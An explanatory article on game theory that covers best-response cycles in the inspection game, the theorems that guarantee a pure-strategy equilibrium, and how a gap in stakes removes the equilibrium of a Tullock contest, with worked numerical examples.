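# Best-response cycles between unequal players and games without a pure-strategy equilibrium

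## What are best responses, best-response dynamics and a pure-strategy equilibrium?

In game theory, a best response is a choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. When every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, nobody gains by changing alone, and the game is in a pure-strategy equilibrium. Some games have no such equilibrium. Whatever the players choose, at least one of them would do better by switching, and that switch gives someone else a reason to switch, so players who keep adjusting cycle through the same choices. Economists find these cycles in models of contests, price competition, elections and traffic, often where the players differ in size or strength.

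In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and a rule that gives every player a number, called the payoff, for each combination of choices. The payoff can represent profit, time saved, votes or anything else the player wants more of.

### The inspection game

Inspection games began in arms control. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces them to work by Dresher and Kuhn, in which one side wants to break a disarmament treaty in secret and the other plans inspections. *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2015) uses a simpler workplace version. A worker chooses whether to work or shirk, and an employer chooses whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. Working costs the worker g in effort and gives the employer output worth v. Inspecting costs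 the employer h. She pays him a wage w unless she inspects and finds him shirking.

With w = 3, g = 1, h = 1 and v = 5, the payoffs are these:

| | Worker works | Worker shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer inspects** | employer v − w − h = 1, worker w − g = 2 | employer −h = −1, worker 0 |
| **Employer does not inspect** | employer v − w = 2, worker w − g = 2 | employer −w = −3, worker w = 3 |

If the employer does not inspect, the worker gets 2 for working and 3 for shirking, so he shirks. The employer then loses 3 but would lose only 1 if she inspected, so she starts inspecting. Under inspection, the worker gets nothing for shirking and 2 for working, so he goes back to work. Inspecting him while he works lowers the employer's payoff by 1, so she stops, and the cycle repeats.

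Each of these choices, made without randomising, is a pure strategy. A pure-strategy equilibrium is a set of pure strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. If u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b) are the payoffs when player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium when u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′ and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′. None of the inspection game's four cells meets this condition. Deng, Deng and colleagues (2015), in *A quantum extension to inspection game*, express this as four inequalities, one per cell: v − w > v − w − h, −h > −w, w − g > 0 and w > w − g. They hold whenever both costs are positive and smaller than the wage. The output v cancels out, so it affects the employer's payoff but not whether the players' best responses cycle.

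### The mixed equilibrium

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The inspection game has an equilibrium once players can mix, as does every game with finitely many players and pure strategies, by a theorem of John Nash. Suppose the worker shirks with probability s. An inspection costs the employer h for certain and saves her the wage w with probability s, so she gains by inspecting when sw > h and loses when sw < h. At s = h/w = 1/3 she is indifferent, and any mix of inspecting and not inspecting is a best response. Suppose she inspects with probability p. Shirking saves the worker g for certain and loses him the wage with probability p, so he is indifferent at p = g/w = 1/3. The game's only equilibrium is s = p = 1/3, where neither player can gain by changing strategy.

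The worker then averages 2, the same as he would get from honest work. The employer averages 1/3, well below the 2 she would get if he worked without supervision.

Oddly, how often the worker shirks at equilibrium depends on the employer's inspection cost and not on his own cost of effort, which instead determines how often she inspects. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, apply the same arithmetic to crime and policing. Their equilibrium crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a catch. Doubling the penalty halves the inspection rate but leaves the crime rate unchanged. Yet when they simulated finite populations whose members copy more successful peers, high penalties did suppress crime. The paradox therefore need not hold in a population that is still adjusting towards equilibrium.

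Indifference also gives a player little reason to keep to the equilibrium probabilities. At the mixed equilibrium, the worker gets 2 whether he shirks one time in three or one time in two. In a laboratory experiment, Nosenzo and colleagues set the wage at 20 and both costs at 15, so the equilibrium probabilities were 3/4 for inspecting and 3/4 for shirking. Employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only about 46% of the time. The players met repeatedly, though, which adds equilibria with less shirking and so may explain some of the gap.

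### When the cycle breaks

If the cost of inspection rises to h = 4 and nothing else changes, inspecting gives the employer −2 if the worker works and −4 if he shirks, while not inspecting gives her 2 and −3. She is better off not inspecting in either case. So she does not inspect, and he shirks. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a pure-strategy equilibrium, even though the outcome is bad for her.

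The employer still wants the worker to work, and he still wants to be paid without working. Only the inspection cost h has changed, and the cycle breaks at h = w, where catching a shirker saves exactly as much as the inspection costs. Effort can also break the cycle. With h back at 1 and g = 4, the wage is too low to make up for the worker's effort, so he shirks whatever the employer does, and she inspects and pays no wage.

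Kolokoltsov and colleagues give similar conditions for a law-enforcement version in which an inspection catches a violator only with probability λ. If the crime brings a profit l and the fine is f, inspection deters violations only when λf > (1 − λ)l. For a profit of 2 and a fine of 3, λ has to exceed 0.4; if it is lower, people violate the rule whether or not there is an inspection. Inspecting must also be worth its cost c to the inspector, which requires λ(l + f) > c.

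### Best-response arrows

Drawing the four cells of the table as the corners of a square shows all of this quickly, without solving anything. Only one player's choice changes along each side, and an arrow there points to the corner that player prefers. A pure-strategy equilibrium is a corner that no arrow leaves. In the inspection game with h = 1, the four arrows form a cycle, so there is no such corner. With h = 4, one arrow reverses, and the corner where the worker shirks and is not inspected becomes an equilibrium.

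A two-by-two game without ties has no pure-strategy equilibrium exactly when the arrows form a loop. If no corner is an equilibrium, at least one arrow leaves each of the four corners. There are only four arrows, so exactly one leaves each corner and the other arrow at that corner enters it, which makes a loop. Conversely, if the arrows form a loop, an arrow leaves every corner, so no corner is an equilibrium. Ties need separate handling. At exactly h = w, the employer is indifferent about inspecting a shirker, so not inspecting is also a best response, and shirking without inspection is an equilibrium.

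Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The graph structure of two-player games*, show that, apart from relabelling, four arrow patterns cover all two-by-two games without ties. Three of them contain a pure-strategy equilibrium. The fourth is a loop, which they name after matching pennies, the standard example of a game with no pure-strategy equilibrium. In that game, two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal them; one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Whoever loses would have won by turning their coin over. *Conversion/Preference Games* (2008) counts the whole cycle of changes of mind as the game's equilibrium, though most of the literature reserves the word for choices that no player wants to change.

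Complete opposition between the players makes a loop much more likely, though most games with two choices each still have a pure-strategy equilibrium. If payoffs are random and independent, each arrow is equally likely to point either way. Two of the 16 possible drawings are loops, so one game in eight has no pure-strategy equilibrium. In a random zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the figure is one in three. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) lists a formula for the expected number of pure-strategy equilibria in a random zero-sum game with n choices per player, (n!)²/(2n − 1)!. For n = 2 it gives 2/3, and since a zero-sum game without ties never has more than one such equilibrium, 2/3 is also the probability of having one. With ten choices each, that probability is about one in nine thousand.

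### Ways of being unequal

Two players in identical positions, with two choices each, cannot produce the loop. Call the choices A and B. If both playing A is unstable, then B is the best response to A; if both playing B is unstable, A is the best response to B; and then one player on A and the other on B is an equilibrium. The loop needs one player who wants to match and one who wants to avoid matching. (With three choices each this no longer holds: rock-paper-scissors has no pure-strategy equilibrium, and its players are perfectly equal.)

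Opposed aims are only one way for players to differ. Others are:

- **Stakes:** winning is worth more to one player than to the other, or trying costs one of them less.
- **Capacity:** one seller can supply most of the market and its rival only a corner of it.
- **Weight:** one player's choice has a larger effect on everybody else, as a convoy of lorries slows a road more than a motorcycle does.
- **Advantage:** one player has a head start in whatever decides the outcome, like a candidate whom voters prefer when the two platforms are equally close to their views.

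Each case is asymmetric in the sense that swapping the players' roles changes the game. A game can also combine these kinds of asymmetry. The employer and the worker have opposed aims, and whether their best responses form a cycle depends on the size of her inspection cost relative to the wage. Only relative size matters. Multiplying all of the worker's payoffs by a thousand gives him far more at stake, but each of his comparisons comes out as before, so every arrow keeps its direction.

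### Existence and adjustment

The usual model of how players adjust is best-response dynamics, a process in which players repeatedly switch to a best response to the others' latest choices. Under alternating updating, they take turns, and each sees the other's newest choice before moving. Under simultaneous updating, they all move at once, each responding to what the others did last time. If the process settles, it has reached a pure-strategy equilibrium, because everyone is then playing a best response. The process therefore never settles in a game without a pure-strategy equilibrium. It can also fail to settle in a game that has one, often because of the order of moves.

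In the inspection game with h = 1, it hardly matters whether the players move in turn or at the same time. Exactly one player wants to change at every corner, so both rules trace the same four steps. The order matters a great deal for two people who only want to meet, whether at the station or at the café. If they start in different places and take turns, the first to move joins the other and they both stay there. If they move at the same time, they keep swapping places forever, even though the game has two pure-strategy equilibria.

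This also happens in other games. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) studies games in which a single function tracks every player's gain from changing their own choice. It proves that when two players have many choices, simultaneous updating almost always ends up alternating between two combinations, (a, b) and (a′, b′), while the crossed pairs (a, b′) and (a′, b) are both equilibria. In the paper's simulations with three or more players, play mostly reached an equilibrium. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (2009) shows more generally that in any game with two or more pure-strategy equilibria, players who update without a common timetable can oscillate indefinitely.

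Taking turns does not guarantee that players will reach an equilibrium either. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, construct a game with three players, two choices each and a single pure-strategy equilibrium. From one starting point, players who move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 cycle forever through four combinations of choices, none of which is the equilibrium. If the next player to move is chosen at random instead, they eventually reach it.

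With two players, fixed and random turn orders are equally likely to lead to a pure-strategy equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues explain that alternating best responses in a finite two-player game without ties must end in a cycle, and that a pure-strategy equilibrium is the shortest possible cycle. About 63% of large random games have at least one such equilibrium. But Heinrich and colleagues show that when players have m choices each, and m is large, they reach one with a probability of only about √(π/m), which is 18% for a hundred choices.

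## Which conditions guarantee a pure-strategy equilibrium?

Economists have three main ways to show that a game must have a pure-strategy equilibrium. The first relies on continuous payoffs without separate peaks, the second on best responses that move in the same direction, and the third on a single function that rises whenever any player makes a profitable move. None of them requires the players to be equal, so a gap in stakes, capacity, weight or advantage can remove the equilibrium only if the game meets none of these three sets of conditions.

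### Continuous payoffs

In 1952, Gérard Debreu, Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published results that now share one name, the Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem. In the form given in MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3*, it guarantees a pure-strategy equilibrium when a game meets these conditions:

- **Choices:** each player's set of choices is non-empty, compact and convex. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, a compact set is bounded and includes its edges. A convex set includes the whole straight line between any two of its points. The numbers from 0 to 100, with both ends included, form a set of this kind.
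- **Continuity:** a small change in anyone's choice never makes a payoff jump.
- **Quasi-concavity:** for any stated payoff level, the player's own choices that give at least that much form a convex set. If the choice is a single number, such as a price, the payoff has no dip between two higher values.

In the proof, an equilibrium is a fixed point, a point that a rule sends to itself. The proof relies on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. Debreu (1975) traces the theorem to a lemma in John von Neumann's 1937 work on economic growth and credits Nash with first applying it to a social equilibrium.

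Kakutani's theorem applies to a rule F that assigns to each point s of a non-empty, compact, convex set S a non-empty, convex subset F(s) of S. The rule must also have a closed graph, meaning that if sₙ approaches s, tₙ approaches t, and each tₙ is in F(sₙ), then t is in F(s). Under these conditions, some point s* belongs to its own set F(s*).

In a game, s is a combination of choices, one per player, and F(s) contains every combination in which each player has switched to a best response to s. If s* belongs to F(s*), everyone is already playing a best response, so s* is an equilibrium. Narahari (2012), in *Existence of Nash Equilibrium*, checks Kakutani's conditions one at a time:

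1. **Every player has a best response.** A continuous function on a compact set always reaches a maximum.
2. **Each player's best responses form a convex set.** They are the choices that give at least the maximum payoff, and quasi-concavity makes any such set convex.
3. **The graph is closed.** If tₙ is a best response to sₙ, then u(tₙ, sₙ) ≥ u(t′, sₙ) for every alternative t′. Because u is continuous, the inequality still holds in the limit, so t is a best response to s.
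4. **The combined set is suitable.** The combinations of choices form a non-empty, compact, convex set because each player's own choices do.

The inspection game shows why step 2 matters. As the worker's probability of shirking rises past one third, the employer's best response jumps from never inspecting to always inspecting. At exactly one third she is indifferent, so the graph of her best responses has a vertical line joining the two levels, and the worker's graph crosses hers on that line. If she could not mix, her graph would have a gap there and the two graphs would not cross. Nash's theorem works the same way for every finite game, because a player's average payoff is linear in his own probabilities and therefore quasi-concave.

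*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extended Kakutani's result to infinite-dimensional spaces, including the space of probability distributions over an interval of choices. Games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs therefore always have a mixed equilibrium, even if the payoffs are not quasi-concave.

### What goes wrong without each condition

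Without compactness, a player may have no best response. Suppose two players each name a number, zero or higher, and whoever names the smaller one pays the other the difference. If they name a and b, their payoffs are a − b and b − a. Both payoffs are continuous and quasi-concave, and the set of choices is convex but has no upper bound. Whatever number a player names, a larger one would earn more, so there is no equilibrium. Randomising doesn't produce one either, since adding 1 to every number in the mix raises the average payoff by 1.

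A cap of 100 solves the problem: both players name 100. If the rules instead require a number below 100, there is again no best response, because a player who names 99.9 would do better with 99.99. That set of choices is bounded but lacks its edge. (In the more familiar version, the larger number simply wins a prize. Payoffs then also jump at ties, so the game breaks two conditions at once.)

The guarantee also requires convex choice sets. Narahari describes two players who each pick a point on a circle, the first wanting to be far from the second and the second wanting to be close to the first. The first player's only best response is the point opposite the second player's, and the second player's only best response is the same point as the first player's. Both responses vary continuously, but at every pair of points at least one player wants to move. Narahari presents this as a failure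 of quasi-concavity, but a circle is not a convex set. If the players choose from a disc instead, the choice sets are convex and only quasi-concavity fails. Continuity is needed as well. *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny 2020) recounts a game by Maurice Sion in which only continuity fails and there is no pure-strategy equilibrium.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The inspection game with h = 4 has a pure-strategy equilibrium even though its players choose between two separate options, which do not form a convex set. Reny describes a 1981 result by Nishimura and Friedman that replaces quasi-concavity and keeps the other conditions. When choices are single numbers, the replacement condition is that, at every combination that is not an equilibrium, at least one player's best responses all lie above that player's current choice or all lie below it.

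### An equilibrium that players never reach

A game can meet every condition of the Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem and still have best responses that cycle. Suppose player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between −1 and 1. Player 1 wants to match y and gets −(x − y)². Player 2 wants to choose the opposite of x and gets −(y + x)². The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. But if player 1 starts at 1 and they take turns playing best responses, player 2 moves to −1, player 1 follows to −1, player 2 moves to 1, and player 1 returns to 1.

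With a payoff of −(y + 2x)², player 2 reacts more strongly, choosing −2x or the closest value the limits allow. If player 1 starts at 0.1, near the equilibrium, their next choices are −0.2, 0.4, −0.8 and 1, and then alternate between −1 and 1. The equilibrium at zero still exists, but players who start anywhere else move away from it.

Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem* covers a wider class of problems, in which other people's actions also limit each agent's choices. In 1954, Arrow and Debreu used this theorem to prove that a competitive economy has an equilibrium, but they did not investigate whether it is stable.

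### Best responses that rise together

A pure-strategy equilibrium exists if every player's best response rises when the others choose more, even if payoffs are not concave. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) study supermodular games, in which the extra payoff from raising one's own choice grows as others raise theirs. For smooth payoffs and one-dimensional choices, the condition is ∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢ∂sⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair of players i and j. It does not restrict ∂²uᵢ/∂sᵢ², so a payoff can have several peaks.

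Sellers of similar products often fit this description. If a high price earns a seller at least as much as a low one when its rival charges little, the advantage of the high price can only grow as the rival charges more. The seller's highest best response therefore never falls when the rival raises its price.

Existence then follows from a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1955. Let f be a function from [0, 1] to itself that never falls, though it may jump upwards. Let x* be the least upper bound of the points where f(x) ≥ x. Each of those points satisfies x ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x*), so x* ≤ f(x*). Applying f to both sides gives f(x*) ≤ f(f(x*)), so f(x*) is also one of those points and cannot exceed x*. Hence f(x*) = x*. The same argument works for several players if f gives each player's highest best response and x ≤ y means that no player's choice is higher in x than in y. Donald Topkis applied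 Tarski's theorem to games in 1979, and Xavier Vives developed the approach in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities* (1990).

For an example outside the Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg theorem, take two sellers with no costs who each charge a whole number of pounds from 0 to 5. A seller who charges p while its rival charges r sells 10 − 2p + r units. Whole numbers do not form a convex set, but the best responses still rise:

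| Rival's price | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best price** | 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 |

Both sellers charging 3 is an equilibrium, and so is both charging 4. If they start at 5 and update simultaneously, they drop to 4 and gain nothing by going lower. If they start at 0, they climb to 3.

This pattern is general. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, explain that a supermodular game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium. When payoffs are continuous, simultaneous best responses fall to an equilibrium if all players start at their highest strategy, and rise to one if all start at their lowest. Players reach the equilibrium from any starting point if there is only one, but may not reach any if there are several. The two people who keep swapping between the station and the café are playing a supermodular game whose highest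 and lowest outcomes are both equilibria. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that in such cases their bounds on long-run behaviour rule out nothing.

How strongly a seller responds to its rivals' prices may depend on its size. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2019 study of Belgian manufacturing by Amiti and colleagues, in which large firms responded strongly to competitors' prices and small firms did not respond at all. That difference alone does not threaten the equilibrium, because a firm that ignores its rivals' prices still never lowers its own price when they raise theirs.

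In a two-player game, the guarantee also holds if each player's best response falls as the other's choice rises. The standard case is two firms that choose how much to produce, where each cuts back when the other expands. We can rank firm 2's outputs in reverse, so that producing less counts as a higher choice. When firm 1 produces more, firm 2 produces less, which is a higher choice on the reversed scale. When firm 2 produces less, firm 1 produces more. Both best responses now rise, so Tarski's theorem applies.

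The trick fails with three players. Suppose three people sit in a ring and each wants to wear a different colour from the person on their left, with only red and blue available. If red counts as higher than blue, each person's best response falls when their neighbour's choice rises. But two colours cannot alternate around a ring of three, so someone always wants to change. *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* notes that such counterexamples are easy to produce, and that William Novshek found an important exception in 1985. Falling best responses do guarantee an equilibrium if each player chooses a number from a closed interval, each responds only to the total of the others' choices, and a mild continuity condition holds.

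Neither version covers two players whose responses run in opposite directions. The employer inspects more when the worker shirks more, but the worker shirks less when the employer inspects more. Reversing the scale for one player's actions reverses both responses, so one still rises and the other still falls.

### Potential games

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced potential games in 1996. In an exact potential game, a single function P of everyone's choices changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches:

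uᵢ(a′, b) − uᵢ(a, b) = P(a′, b) − P(a, b),

where a and a′ are choices for player i and b stands for everyone else's. For existence, it is enough that P rises with every profitable move. A finite game has finitely many combinations of choices, and P can never return to a value it has left behind, so profitable moves must eventually run out. The players are then at an equilibrium. Conversely, every finite game in which profitable moves always run out has a function of this kind.

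Suppose two firms choose between technical standards A and B. Firm 1 prefers A and firm 2 prefers B, but both gain from using the same one. The cells give firm 1's payoff, firm 2's payoff and P:

| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 5, 2; P = 4 | −1, −2; P = 0 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | −5, −4; P = −6 | 1, 4; P = 2 |

If each firm starts with the standard it likes less, P is −6. If firm 1 switches first, it gains 10 and P rises to 4. If firm 2 switches first, it gains 8 and P rises to 2. Either way, they end up on a shared standard, which neither wants to leave. Multiplying firm 1's payoffs by a thousand would mean its gains no longer equal the changes in P, but every profitable move would still raise P, so the equilibria would remain.

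The inspection game with h = 1 has no potential function, because P would have to rise at all four steps of the loop and still return to its starting value. The three-player game of Heinrich and colleagues has no potential function for the same reason, since its players can cycle without reaching their only equilibrium.

A potential P guarantees that players settle only if they move one at a time. When they all move at once, P can fall even though each move alone would have raised it. The simultaneous oscillations that Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found can occur this way. The best-known potential games are congestion games, in which the cost of a road or network link depends on how many players use it.

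### The downward-jump test

Suppose two players each choose a number from an interval such as [0, 1], and best responses are unique. Write b₂(x) for player 2's best response to x, and b₁(y) for player 1's best response to y. The composite response c(x) = b₁(b₂(x)) is player 1's best response to player 2's best response to x. If c(x) = x, then x and b₂(x) are best responses to each other, so they form a pure-strategy equilibrium. Conversely, if x is player 1's choice in a pure-strategy equilibrium, then c(x) = x. A pure-strategy equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the graph of c meets the diagonal.

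The graph of c(x) starts on or above the diagonal y = x at x = 0, because c(0) cannot be negative, and ends on or below it at x = 1, because c(1) cannot exceed 1. A continuous graph must therefore meet the diagonal at some x from 0 to 1. Upward jumps don't change this, because they can only carry the graph from below the diagonal to above it, and it must still come back down. The graph can avoid meeting the diagonal only by jumping down across it.

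The proof resembles Tarski's. Suppose c has no downward jumps, and let x* be the least upper bound of the points where c(x) ≥ x.

- Points with c(x) ≥ x lie at x* or arbitrarily close below it. Since c does not drop on reaching x*, c(x*) ≥ x*.
- If x* = 1, then c(x*) ≤ x* because c never exceeds 1. Otherwise c(x) < x everywhere to the right of x*, and since c does not drop just after x*, c(x*) ≤ x*.

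So c(x*) = x*. If there is no equilibrium, one of these steps must fail, which means c jumps down across the diagonal at x*.

The position of the jump matters as well as its direction. If c is 0.8 up to x = 0.5 and 0.6 afterwards, it jumps down but stays above the diagonal, then meets the diagonal at x = 0.6, which gives an equilibrium. If c drops to 0.2 instead, there is no equilibrium, and player 1 alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. A jump across the diagonal does not always rule out an equilibrium, because the graph may meet the diagonal elsewhere.

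When best responses are unique, the Debreu-Fan-Glicksberg conditions make them continuous, so c has no jumps. If both responses rise, or both fall, c rises and can jump only upwards. If the game has a potential, the graph of c meets the diagonal somewhere, but c may still jump downwards elsewhere.

*Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses* (Amir and De Castro, 2013) uses the composite response to find equilibria in games between unequal players. The theorem requires one player's response to be continuous and rising, while the other's may rise and fall as long as it never jumps down. In a mirror-image version, one response must be continuous and falling, and the other must never jump up. Each player's choice must be a single number, and the method does not extend to three or more players without further assumptions.

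The composite can also jump down when neither response does. In an example adapted from Amir and De Castro, player 2 responds to x with 1 − x. Player 1 responds to y with y/2 if y is at most 1/2, and with (1 + y)/2 if it is higher. As x rises past 1/2, player 2's choice falls below 1/2 and player 1's response drops from about 3/4 to about 1/4. The composite therefore jumps across the diagonal without meeting it. If player 1 starts at 0.4, their next choices are 0.8, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.025, so the swings grow towards the two ends of the interval.

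Interchangeable players avoid this problem if their shared response function has no downward jumps. Such a function must meet the diagonal, and any point where it does is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the same thing. McManus in the 1960s, and Roberts and Sonnenschein in 1976, used this to prove that identical firms choosing quantities have an equilibrium when their costs are convex, meaning that each extra unit costs at least as much to make as the last. Under that condition, a firm never cuts its output by more than its rivals' total output has risen, so its response cannot jump down. In the example above, the unequal pair has no equilibrium, but two players who both responded with 1 − x would have one at 1/2, and two who both used player 1's response would have equilibria at 0 and at 1.

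## How does a gap in stakes remove the equilibrium of a contest?

In a contest, players spend money or effort to win a prize, and the losers do not get back what they spent. Examples include companies lobbying for a licence and laboratories racing for a patent. Gordon Tullock published the standard model in 1980. With two players, whether it has a pure-strategy equilibrium depends on how much more the prize is worth to one of them and on how strongly effort affects the outcome. If effort has a mild effect, this equilibrium exists however large the gap in stakes. If the effect is very strong, it does not exist even when the players are equal. Between these cases, a wide enough gap removes the equilibrium that equal players would have.

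### The Tullock contest

Suppose two firms lobby for a licence that is worth 1 to the strong firm and ω to the weak one, where ω is below 1. They spend x₁ and x₂ at the same time, and the strong firm wins with probability

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ).

The weak firm wins with probability p₂ = 1 − p₁, and if neither firm spends anything, each wins with probability 1/2. The strong firm's payoff is p₁ − x₁, and the weak firm's is ωp₂ − x₂.

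The exponent r sets how much effort affects the odds of winning. At r = 0, both firms have an equal chance, whatever they spend. A firm that spends twice as much as its rival has odds of 2 to 1 at r = 1, about 2.8 to 1 at r = 1.5 and 4 to 1 at r = 2. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) calls r the accuracy of the contest and gives examples of how organisers change it, such as by varying the number of judges who hear a case or the way a football competition breaks ties.

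A gap in costs has the same effect as a gap in stakes. Dividing all of the weak firm's payoffs by ω does not change its best responses, but the firm now values the licence at 1 and has a cost of 1/ω per unit of effort. A lobbyist who values the licence half as much therefore behaves like one who is half as efficient.

### The only candidate for an equilibrium

There is no equilibrium in which a firm spends nothing. If both spend nothing, either could win for certain by spending a tiny amount. If only one spends nothing, the other is certain to win with any positive amount, so it would always rather spend less.

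Both efforts must therefore be positive, and at each firm's best response the last unit of spending must bring in exactly what it costs. Differentiating the two payoffs and multiplying each condition by that firm's own effort gives

x₁ = r p₁p₂ and x₂ = ωr p₁p₂.

So x₂ = ωx₁. That fixes the winning probabilities at p₁ = 1/(1 + ωʳ) and p₂ = ωʳ/(1 + ωʳ), and the only candidate is

x₁ = rωʳ / (1 + ωʳ)², x₂ = ωx₁.

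The weak firm's payoff there is ωp₂ − x₂ = ωp₂(1 − rp₁). It is non-negative only if rp₁ ≤ 1, which means

r ≤ 1 + ωʳ.

If this condition fails, the weak firm would do better by spending nothing, so the candidate is not an equilibrium and the game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Kofi Nti established the condition in 1999, and it is sufficient as well as necessary. With r between 1 and 2, a firm's payoff first dips as its own effort rises from zero, then climbs to a single peak and falls again. If the payoff at the peak is at least as high as the payoff from spending nothing, no other effort can beat it.

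For equal players, ω = 1 and the limit on r is 2. It falls to about 1.69 when ω = 0.8, to 1.38 when ω = 0.5 and to 1.08 when ω = 0.1. Looked at the other way, a contest with r = 1.5 has an equilibrium only if the licence is worth at least 0.63 as much to the weak firm as to the strong one. The limit never falls to 1, so at r = 1 or below no gap is wide enough to remove the equilibrium. (Other contests can behave in the opposite way: *A Nested Contest* blends a Tullock contest with one that the bigger spender always wins, and finds a pure-strategy equilibrium only when the players are sufficiently unequal.)

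When r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, the strong firm spends 0.289 in the candidate equilibrium and the weak firm spends 0.145. The weak firm then wins 26% of the time, which is worth 0.131 to it, so it loses 0.014 on average. It would lose 0.017 if it cut its spending to 0.065, and 0.018 if it raised it to 0.2. Its payoff has a local maximum at 0.145, but it loses money at every positive level of spending, so its only profitable change is to quit.

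### The cycle

Quitting does not settle matters, because the strong firm then has no reason to go on spending. To follow what happens next, suppose the firms can spend only multiples of 0.01 and take turns playing best responses. The strong firm starts at 0.01 against a rival that has quit:

| Move | Strong firm spends | Weak firm spends | Strong firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.01 | 0 | 100% |
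| Weak firm returns | 0.01 | 0.05 | 8% |
| Strong firm responds | 0.17 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Weak firm responds | 0.17 | 0.19 | 46% |
| Strong firm responds | 0.32 | 0.19 | 69% |
| Weak firm quits | 0.32 | 0 | 100% |
| Strong firm relaxes | 0.01 | 0 | 100% |

After six moves the firms are back where they started. When the strong firm spends almost nothing, the weak firm can buy a 92% chance of the licence for 0.05, so it re-enters the contest. Each firm then raises its spending in response to the other. Once the strong firm spends 0.32, the weak firm can't break even at any level of spending, so it gives up.

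The weak firm's decision to quit is sudden. At the peak of its payoff it spends ωrp₁p₂ to win a prize worth ωp₂ on average, so competing pays only if rp₁ ≤ 1, or equivalently

p₂ ≥ (r − 1)/r.

At r = 1.5, a firm that cannot profitably raise its chance of winning to one third drops from a substantial effort straight to zero. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes the same break for any number of contestants. Contestants with r at or below 1 reduce their effort smoothly as competition grows, while those with r above 1 stop abruptly once their chance of winning has fallen to (r − 1)/r.

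With r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, the weak firm quits once the strong firm spends more than about 0.265. If the strong firm spends 0.26, the weak firm's best response is 0.17, and the strong firm's best response to that is 0.31. If the strong firm spends 0.27, the weak firm spends nothing, and the strong firm's best response is 0.01. The strong firm's composite response therefore falls from 0.31 to 0.01 in a single step, which is the downward jump that a missing equilibrium requires. It is above the diagonal for every effort up to 0.26 and below it for every effort from 0.27.

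None of the three usual guarantees of a pure-strategy equilibrium applies to this contest. The weak firm's payoff has a dip that breaks quasi-concavity, and the payoffs jump when both efforts are zero. The two best responses also move in opposite directions, because extra effort changes the odds most when the firms are level. When the weak firm spends more, it brings the contest closer to level, so the strong firm spends more too. When the strong firm spends more, it pulls further ahead, so the weak firm spends less. Finally, the cycle of profitable moves rules out a potential function, as in the inspection game.

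### The semi-mixed equilibrium

The firms can reach an equilibrium if the weak one randomises between quitting and competing. The strong firm then chooses a single effort level, because its rival might compete. Wang (2010) constructed this semi-mixed equilibrium in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, and it can be derived in three steps.

1. **The weak firm must be indifferent.** Quitting gives it zero, so the positive effort y that it sometimes makes must also give it zero. It therefore wins with probability exactly (r − 1)/r when it competes, and spends everything it expects to gain: y = ω(r − 1)/r.
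2. **The strong firm's effort must produce that probability.** When the weak firm competes, its odds of winning are (y/x₁)ʳ, and they have to equal r − 1. This gives x₁ = y/(r − 1)^(1/r).
3. **The strong firm must be willing to choose that effort.** If the weak firm competes with probability q, the strong firm's last unit of spending pays for itself when x₁ = qrp₁p₂. Putting in the probabilities from the first step gives q = ω/(r − 1)^(1/r).

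The probability q is at most 1 exactly when r is at or above the limit 1 + ωʳ, so this equilibrium begins where the pure-strategy one ends. At r = 1.5 and ω = 0.5, the strong firm spends 0.265, and the weak firm spends 0.167 with probability q = 0.79 and nothing otherwise. The strong firm's spending leaves the weak firm indifferent between spending 0.167 and spending nothing. If the strong firm spent almost nothing, it would win only when the weak firm stayed out, about 21% of the time. By spending 0.265, it wins 74% of the time and has an average payoff of 0.47.

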